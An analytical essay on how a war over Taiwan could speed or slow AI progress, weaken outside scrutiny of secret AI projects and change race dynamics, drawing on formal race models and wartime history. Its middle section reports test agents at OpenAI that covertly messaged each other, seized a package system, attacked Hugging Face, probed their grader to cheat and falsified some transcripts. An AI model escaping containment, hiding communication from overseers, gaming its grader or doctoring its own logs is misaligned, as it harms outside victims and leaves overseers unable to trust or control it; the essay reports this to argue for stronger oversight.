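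Pooling knowledge might carry over better to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their training methods from one another, so each has to repeat work that another has already done. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. The US government could use these agreements to get the companies to share what they know, much as it did with penicillin makers in the Second World War.

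The war in Ukraine has shortened the development of weapons that already existed. Ukrainian drone makers commonly say they change radios and software within weeks, where a peacetime weapons programme would take years. Soldiers tell them almost at once when Russian jamming defeats a design, and a failed drone is cheap to replace. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what works and spreading it to other countries.

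This applies to software for guiding drones or choosing targets much more than to frontier models. Developers quickly learn from combat whether a drone can find a tank under jamming, but they learn little about how to train a model that can do scientific research. A training run that occupies a large data centre for months is also too expensive to treat as disposable.

Rivalry can also speed up research in peacetime, as it did when the United States reached the moon. The Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues that strategic competition has historically accelerated transformative technologies and even caused some of them. Since AI companies are already racing, war would speed up their work less than it sped up the development of penicillin.

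### Whether war would speed AI up or slow it down

In December 2025, the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* stood at 18%, so its traders thought the damage to chip supply would probably outweigh any military research boom. It had only about 15 traders, who used play money, and it will be void if there is no war. One of them thought such a war would be too short for extra research to make up for the lost chips.

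A rough calculation suggests that the answer changes over time. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of chip losses. The stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year in peace, but without Taiwan's plants it grows each year by only 15% of its pre-war size, and algorithms improve threefold a year. The calculation also assumes that the government gives the frontier companies every AI chip in the country, which triples their compute once. The table shows their effective compute as a multiple of its level when the war began.

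| | Peace | War, chips stay with their present users | War, frontier companies get all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Two years | 56 | 12 | 35 |
| Three years | 422 | 39 | 117 |

If the wartime project could use every chip, it would stay ahead of its peacetime equivalent for about 17 months and then fall behind. If banks, hospitals and the armed forces kept their share, so that the government could only double the companies' compute, the lead would last about 11 months. If the war spared enough plants to keep chip deliveries at half the planned level, the fully mobilised project would stay ahead for more than two years.

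To catch up by the end of the third year, the project in the last column would need algorithms to improve about 4.6-fold a year instead of threefold. Pooling the companies' methods and having AI systems do more of the research might each provide some of the extra improvement, but having fewer new chips for experiments would slow progress.

If the United States excluded foreign nationals from a wartime AI project, it could lose experienced people faster than it could train replacements. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. The United States has already barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in peacetime.

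Relaxing rules would not speed up AI development much, because the US government had few binding rules on frontier AI to begin with. Relaxing permit requirements for power plants and data centres might help more. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) also doubts that a country can gain a lasting lead by abandoning safety rules. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that clear rules can encourage investment. The shrinking gap is weaker evidence for wartime, when China would find it harder to copy American models. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may not affect innovation in the same way as AI rules.

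Over ten years, the effect on AI progress depends mostly on how soon countries rebuild the chip industry. The long-run effects that Gross and Sampat found suggest a wartime programme could leave behind new plants, trained engineers and a habit of public spending. But those effects followed the Second World War, which left American factories and universities undamaged. After a war over Taiwan, governments would be replacing some of the world's most productive factories while their economies recovered from trillions of dollars in losses. Ten years after such a war, AI would more likely be behind its peacetime path than ahead of it, though this is very uncertain.

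War's effect on when AGI arrives therefore depends on how close it was when the war began. A government less than a year and a half from AGI might reach it sooner by mobilising, while one five years away would probably reach it later if it lost Taiwan's chips. Leaders are also more likely to order an all-out effort if they believe AGI is near, so war might speed up the last stage of development and delay the earlier ones.

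### Whether a delay would help safety

A slowdown could give alignment researchers more time before AI systems become too powerful to control. They could keep studying existing models even if no new chips arrived. If progress slowed by 40%, the same advance would take about 1.7 times as long.

The extra time would help only if the war slowed safety research less than the rest of AI development. In this example, safety researchers would have to work at more than 60% of their peacetime pace to learn more before a given model arrived than they would have in peacetime. They might well fall short, because they also need chips and access to frontier models, and a government that wanted weapons would be tempted to reassign both the chips and the researchers. They may also be able to learn some of what they need only from more capable models, which would be delayed too.

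The delay could end abruptly. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms while chips were scarce, and when chip plants reopened, companies could apply several years of improvements to a rapidly growing supply of compute. The most dangerous period might then be shorter than in peacetime. If the war began when AGI was already close, mobilisation could prevent any delay.

### How to make a government project safer

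If a government did take over, the design of its project would matter a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features for an American project to build AGI, without taking a position on whether there should be one:

- Information escalation: technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. They also have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
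- Pause protocols: both technical staff and leaders can stop the work in an emergency, and each new stage requires a positive case that it is safe.
- Board oversight: technical experts with legal authority from Congress can approve or reject the training of new models and the permissions those models receive.
- Audit and risk monitoring: internal auditors examine how the project handles risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
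- A geopolitics division: specialists follow rival projects and prepare for military threats, the theft of a model, a foreign AGI, or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- A verification project: engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, for instance with mechanisms inside the chips.
- An automated research plan: the board limits how far AI systems may speed up AI research, and increases oversight as they do more of it.

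The emergency channel has a precedent in CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Choosing when to require routine reports is harder. OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. At the peacetime growth rate in the table, a doubling takes about four months and a sixfold increase takes almost eleven.

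Some of these features would suit wartime better than others. Commanders already want fast warnings and good intelligence about rivals, so they would have their own reasons to support an emergency channel and a geopolitics division. A pause would be much harder to defend while the other side kept working. The board would matter most then, but its members would have to overrule a president who believed that stopping meant losing the war. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to remain free to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely. The leadership would be better able to do so if Congress protected the board's powers before a war began.

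Merging the companies could also concentrate too much power in a few hands. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would probably be worse than several, mainly for this reason. A government could keep at least two projects and have each test the other's models. With no new chips arriving, however, the projects would have to split the compute that made a single project attractive.

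## Secrecy and the loss of outside scrutiny

A wartime AI project would almost certainly be secret, whether a government ran it or gave orders to the companies. Secrecy would hide the work from the enemy, but also from the outsiders who now catch some of the developers' mistakes. No known frontier project has been that secret, so the evidence comes from an accident at OpenAI in 2026, two secret weapons programmes of the twentieth century, and a formal model of how rivals behave when they cannot see each other's progress.

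### What outsiders learn in peacetime

Companies usually publish a safety report when they release a major model, but each company chooses which tests to run and what to say about them. Independent evaluators can look deeper. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let one of them, METR, test models they used internally and read the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies could block the release of confidential evidence but could not edit METR's conclusions. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run tests. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that models can increasingly sustain long, complex hacking operations.

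Most of this access is voluntary, and the law would not require it in wartime. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An order like the one that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models in June would also shut out the British institute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent had to exploit did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in the system that supplied their software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*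 (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They broke into parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July.

There had been earlier signs. OpenAI later disclosed that in late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package system. Staff took the system offline, added safeguards and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

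Much of what happened next would have been difficult or illegal in a classified project. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system driven by a model the company had not identified. In wartime a company could still detect such an attack, but officials might ask it to keep quiet. If agents escaped from a secret American project during a war with China, the victim and most of the government would probably blame China. Someone might order retaliation before the few people who knew of the project realised their own agents were responsible.

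OpenAI found the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, the victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer. Two days later its monitoring raised an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name. A secret project with the same monitoring might also have found the files, but its staff would have needed permission to discuss them with a company whose employees had no security clearance, while the agents might still have been uncontained.

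OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the package system, about the previously unknown flaws its agents had exploited, so that JFrog could fix them for every customer. A government at war might prefer to keep such flaws secret and use them in its own cyberattacks. The United States already has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and on 29 July OpenAI agreed terms for an outside investigation. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent parts of six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in depth with nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300, and they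 revised their report substantially. If the project had been classified, they would have needed clearances to enter it, and the public would not have seen their report.

METR's work changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that they could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked, because they expected it to reject an answer obtained by cheating. Better protection for the answers would not have removed that reason for the attack. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts as experiments, so a developer cannot simply trust its own logs.

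Even this investigation was narrow. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A full inquiry into such causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text. Classification would remove this form of scrutiny, which already depends heavily on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

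Outsiders also learn from staff who speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. The company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, and the public evidence is inconclusive. But the researchers could at least tell the public their side, whereas staff who revealed comparable details of a classified project could go to prison.

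### Two secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project's Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 22,000 people at its peak in 1945. Most did not know they were enriching uranium for the bomb. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from the Los Alamos laboratory and saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*.

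The army officers at the plant knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and thought smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which makes a chain reaction much easier to start. Less than a kilogram of uranium-235 in solution can sustain one, compared with about 50 kilograms of bare metal. Radiation from an accident could have killed people nearby and the accident could have stopped production, though it would not have destroyed the town.

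The army's secrecy had kept the plant's staff from learning a simple fact they needed to work safely, so Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had told him to say, if the army objected, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood the physics. The officer in charge thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Engineers then changed how they stored and processed the uranium. Feynman was recalling these events thirty years later and may have embellished them, but the physics is not in doubt.

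Something similar happened at OpenAI without any classification. One team knew about the agents' messages in May, but the leaders handling the July alert did not understand the messages' importance. Military compartments, which give each person only the facts their job requires, would make such observations even harder to connect.

Secrecy caused problems after an accident in the Soviet biological weapons programme. On 2 April 1979, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that they had identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later gave a second-hand account of the cause. He wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had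 recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without the filter.

The military did not tell the city's doctors what their patients had breathed in. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated that explanation in the United States, where Meselson himself found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, thirteen years after the release. Until then, no outsider could ask whether similar laboratories had the same weakness.

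An AI accident could stay hidden if it harmed only the project's own systems. A large attack on other companies would be harder to conceal, but a government could lie about the cause, as Soviet officials did when they blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk.

### Whether secrecy makes rivals race harder

Secrecy also affects how much risk each side takes to win, and can sometimes reduce it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Every precaution slows a state down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster that harms both. The paper compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public.

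The result depends on decisiveness, which measures how reliably the better-performing project wins. If m is decisiveness and d is a state's lead in performance, the state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)). Abandoning all its precautions raises a state's performance by 1, so a lead of 0.1 is small. That lead gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 95% when m is 30.

When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting precautions. Public knowledge then lowers the risk, because a state that knows it is far behind has no reason to give up safety for speed. When decisiveness is high and the rivals are close, public knowledge raises the risk, because each state knows that a little more speed would win and gives up nearly all its precautions to get it.

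The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, shows how large these effects can be. Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.9, meaning a rival's safe victory is almost as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are public, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead in capability divided by 0.9, capped at 1. If each state knows only its own capability, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its capability divided by 1.9, also capped at 1.

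| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster, capabilities public | Chance of disaster, each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 89% | 21% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 37% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 38% | 30% |

In this example, secrecy is safer on average but much more dangerous when one state is far ahead. In a simulation with the same enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6.

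Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that rush. In the space race, the two sides really were close, and the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 made the United States speed up. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations and other political pressures also influenced both races.

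War would change each condition in the model. It would raise enmity, which increases the risk whether or not capabilities are public. It would also hide capabilities, as companies stopped releasing AI systems and publishing results. The effect on decisiveness is less certain. Attacks on data centres and shortages of chips would lower decisiveness by making the race depend more on luck. But decisiveness tends to rise as a project nears completion and its builders learn what remains to be done. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939–40, but by 1942 American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take.

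Secrecy might therefore reduce corner-cutting late in a close race, but increase it early on or when one side has a large lead. A seven-month American lead is hard to classify, because it could be small if progress is steady and large if AI is rapidly improving itself.

In the model, each state also knows how safe its own project is. The officers at Oak Ridge did not know this about theirs, and neither did OpenAI in early July. Secrecy could make two governments race less hard but leave each with more undetected faults. A government can, however, hide an AI model's capabilities from the enemy and still let inspectors see its failures.

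### What secrecy protects

Copying a model's weights takes far less time than training the model. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China could close a seven-month gap at once, and during a chip shortage it might have no other way to do so. Secrecy would also slow a rival that relies on copying.

Every outside organisation with access is another possible target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a wartime intelligence service would probably try harder.

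These are good reasons to guard weights and methods closely, but weaker reasons to hide accidents. Secrecy also often keeps information from a country's own overseers more effectively than from foreign spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, while Vice President Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived.

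A sudden stop in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If American AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, Chinese analysts would try to infer why, and they might overestimate American progress.

The Allies made that mistake about Germany. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but Allied investigators found strong evidence of this only in November 1944, in papers seized at Strasbourg. In the meantime, fear of a German bomb drove the American effort. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Franklin Roosevelt about the danger in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Better information might not have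 stopped the project, though, since it continued after the discovery at Strasbourg and after Germany surrendered.

Rivals could misjudge an AI project even more easily, since satellite images cannot show what its models can do. Spies might correct some errors, but a government at war has reason to distrust reassuring reports that the enemy could have planted.

### Scrutiny inside a secret project

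Governments could give independent evaluators security clearances and let them work inside the project. Feynman's role at Oak Ridge is an encouraging precedent. He came from a different laboratory, already had access to the secret, and had the backing of a director the army needed. More recently, specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting for knowledge useful in building nuclear weapons.

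Security clearances often take months, so a government that waited until war broke out would have few cleared evaluators when it needed them. Evaluators also need compute. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, mostly to search through transcripts too long for people to read, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold to allow this. In wartime, commanders short of chips might refuse to give evaluators that much compute.

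The models that helped METR were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found many errors in their analysis and could not rule out that the models had misled it on purpose. Inspectors in a sealed facility might have only the project's own models to help them, so they should be able to bring in a model from a different developer.

Evaluators with security clearances may still lack independence. They cannot publish secret findings, and a project's leaders can ignore these evaluators unless they also report to someone with power over the project, such as a committee of Congress. The government can also withdraw their clearances, and American courts have been reluctant to review such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

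Internal inspectors could start work sooner. At OpenAI, they would have needed access to every team's reports and the authority to stop a test. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is a promising precedent. Much of its work is secret, but its headquarters keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and it has had no known reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Inspecting AI would be harder, because the navy's engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models.

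Staff also need a lawful way to report concerns above their managers. Under a 1998 law, employees of US intelligence agencies can take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, and later rules forbid managers to retaliate by revoking their clearances. Congress could extend the same protection to everyone working on a wartime AI project, including company employees. Staff might use such a channel to raise concerns like Korbak's main complaint. He had warned for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. A cleared committee with technical advisers could investigate such a warning without revealing anything to an enemy.

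But legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak. According to The Indian Express, the three fired researchers feared that their dismissal would silence former colleagues. Those colleagues were risking their jobs in peacetime, and wartime staff might also fear that coworkers would see them as helping the enemy.

Even a project that refused all these measures could keep complete records for a later investigation. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the KGB. In 1993 they and American colleagues used this material to publish evidence that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. An AI project could store every agent's transcript on a separate system that the agents cannot reach. OpenAI's agents researched ways to edit their transcripts, so the project would have to build that system before it ran the tests.

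## How wartime stakes change the trade-off between speed and safety

A government at war would probably accept a higher chance of losing control of AI than in peacetime, because defeat would look worse and delay more dangerous. How much higher depends on how hostile the two sides already were, how many projects are competing, and how much speed a project gains by cutting corners on safety. War could change the last two in ways that favor safety. Leaders might also be more cautious if they believed a failed system would destroy their own country along with the enemy's. The evidence comes from several formal models, one experiment with volunteers, and the two world wars.

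### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

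Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that abandons every precaution gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of that difference if μ is 10.

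In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI developers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
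- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

A team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain from doing so equals the loss. Setting se/μ = 1/n gives this level as s = μ/(ne), capped at 1, which represents complete safety. A team at any other level gains by moving toward this one, whether by cutting precautions or restoring them.

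With two teams and μ equal to 1, enmity of 0.5 gives s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, so there is no disaster. Enmity of 1 gives s = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. The risk rises because losing matters more to each team, not because either has become less competent or less informed.

The model is useful mainly for showing which changes raise or lower the risk. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured e or μ for a real race and the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

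### What war would change

War would almost certainly raise enmity, meaning how bad each side thinks it would be for the other to win the AI race. If China led in AI, the United States might lose markets and influence in peacetime, but in wartime it might lose its fleet or be forced to accept China's terms. A limited war over Taiwan would raise enmity less than a war in which either government expected to fall.

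However, enmity may already be close to its maximum before a war. In the two-team example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 17 percentage points to the chance of disaster, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds fewer than six. If leaders already believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, most of the risk that enmity adds is present before any fighting starts.

Some wartime leaders might even prefer a disaster to an enemy victory, which would put enmity above 1. Armstrong and his co-authors left this case out, but extending their formula to an enmity of 2 gives a 75% chance of disaster with two teams.

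Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In wartime, a government could merge its companies into one project, which would leave fewer teams. In the model, a team with many rivals has little chance of winning, so it loses little by making its own AI less safe. Having fewer teams would reduce this problem.

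*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model of a race between three companies whose AI can already automate the engineering of new models. If they race, they reach AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so only the contrast is informative. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

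In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. A wartime government could order a common pace, though it would probably choose a fast one.

War could raise or lower μ. If bombing or blockade left one side with far fewer chips, differences in capability would matter more and corner-cutting less, so μ would rise. A general slowdown would also raise μ, because a project would fall less far behind during six weeks of testing. But chips would also be scarcer, so researchers would give up more by using each one for safety tests. And if the two sides were nearly level late in the race, skipping those tests might determine which side won.

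| | Teams | Enmity | μ | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mild peacetime rivals | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Five mild peacetime rivals | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| Two national projects at war | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Three national projects at war | 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Two at war, cutting corners matters more | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Two at war, capability matters more | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

In this table, a war between two national projects is slightly safer than a peacetime race among five companies. The comparison understates the relative danger of war because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity. OpenAI and Anthropic surely mind losing to each other less than either country would mind losing a war. Merging companies into national projects would therefore remove the milder rivalries and leave the most hostile one.

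### Whether the assumptions hold

In the model, safety always slows development. A commenter on the forum post *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. Carelessness can also cause delays. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Abiri adds that some companies find that well-designed rules streamline their work.

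The objection is right about everyday reliability, which any army would want, but it is weaker for precautions against loss of control. A system that follows orders only until it has a chance to escape would perform as well until then as a trustworthy one. Developers who did not check for such behaviour would save time and might notice no difference until it was too late to stop the system.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, a president has elections to win, and the executives who promoted the race in Washington have products to sell. A leader's interests may differ most from the country's when a war is going badly. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's leaders in the First World War kept taking larger gambles because even a modest defeat would have cost them power. In January 1917 they approved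 unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The navy had promised Britain would give up within months. Instead, the United States entered in April and Germany lost the war.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that people take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people play a game in which a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

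The link with falling behind came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically fragile, while the response to the opponent's last move was more robust. The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how a president would treat a risk to everyone. But it suggests that warnings about danger may influence a competitor less than the rival's last move does.

A country with a wide lead can put more effort into safety and still stay ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute over China at about nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute without losing a similar share of their lead.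 IFP's estimate implies about three months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio. At that rate, using half of all American frontier compute for safety work would shorten the lead by roughly three months.

War could take away the time for safety work that a lead in AI allows, even if the lead survived. A government that was ahead in AI but losing the war at sea would want to use its best model immediately, however far behind the enemy's laboratories were.

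Finally, the model ends when one team wins, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loser might go on to build its own system. If each of two systems had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and the first did not stop the second, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75%.

### When a shared disaster restrains both sides

Fear of mutual destruction, which underlies nuclear deterrence, could also make leaders more careful with AI in wartime than in peacetime, because they would be thinking about national survival every day. Formal models support this view under some conditions and contradict it under others.

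Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states, where luck plays only a small part, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

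In this case, their formulas make a joint pause stable, meaning neither state gains by breaking it, if the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. For a state to pause while its rival races, that ratio must be almost nine.

These conditions can be restated as levels of enmity. If C is that ratio, enmity is 1/(1 + C).

| | Both can sustain a pause if enmity is below | A state would pause alone if enmity is below |
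|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, luck plays a small part | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Evenly matched, luck plays a larger part | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A war that pushed enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore make a joint pause impossible to sustain in either case. But fighting would also make the race depend more on luck, which leaves more room for restraint. A strong lead would also make the leader more willing to pause alone. If it had an 80% chance of winning and luck mattered little, it would do so at an enmity of up to 0.25, compared with 0.10 if the two states were level. The follower would keep racing unless its own enmity was slightly lower still.

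Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies that can change speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, the only stable outcome is for both to race. If the risk is high, that outcome is no longer stable. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

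Companies in the model slow down to protect their future profits, so their restraint depends on patience. A government that might lose the war this year has less reason to care about later years. It also might not survive defeat, whereas the companies stay in business when they fall behind.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that the prospect of a larger shared disaster does not make rivals more careful. Tan considers two players who are already racing and must each decide when to deploy a system. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each player compares going first with going second. A worse disaster therefore does not delay deployment, but it does widen the range of conditions in which both players rush towards an outcome with a negative expected value.

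The models differ on whether a state can lower the total risk by holding back. In those that allow restraint, it can, because the rival might slow down too or the more careful side might win. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't lower the risk because the rival's system will be just as dangerous. Tan notes that a RAND model, in which high enough risk makes restraint stable, applies to players who have not yet started racing. A war that began after both governments had committed to building superintelligence would be closer to Tan's case. A war that began earlier, with the enemy short of chips and years from finishing, would leave more room for restraint.

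Katzke and Futerman show how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on beliefs about the enemy. In their example, the United States thinks that building it has a 10% chance of ending in a fatal loss of control. If the United States does not build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If American leaders consider loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, they build because the risk is lower.

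The answer changes if loss of control is sufficiently worse than domination. Suppose it is k times as bad, and a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm is 10k from building and 2k + 18 from holding back, so the United States builds only if k is below 2.25. If war convinced American leaders that China had a 60% chance of building superintelligence, they would build for any k below 13.5, and so even if they considered loss of control ten times as bad as domination.

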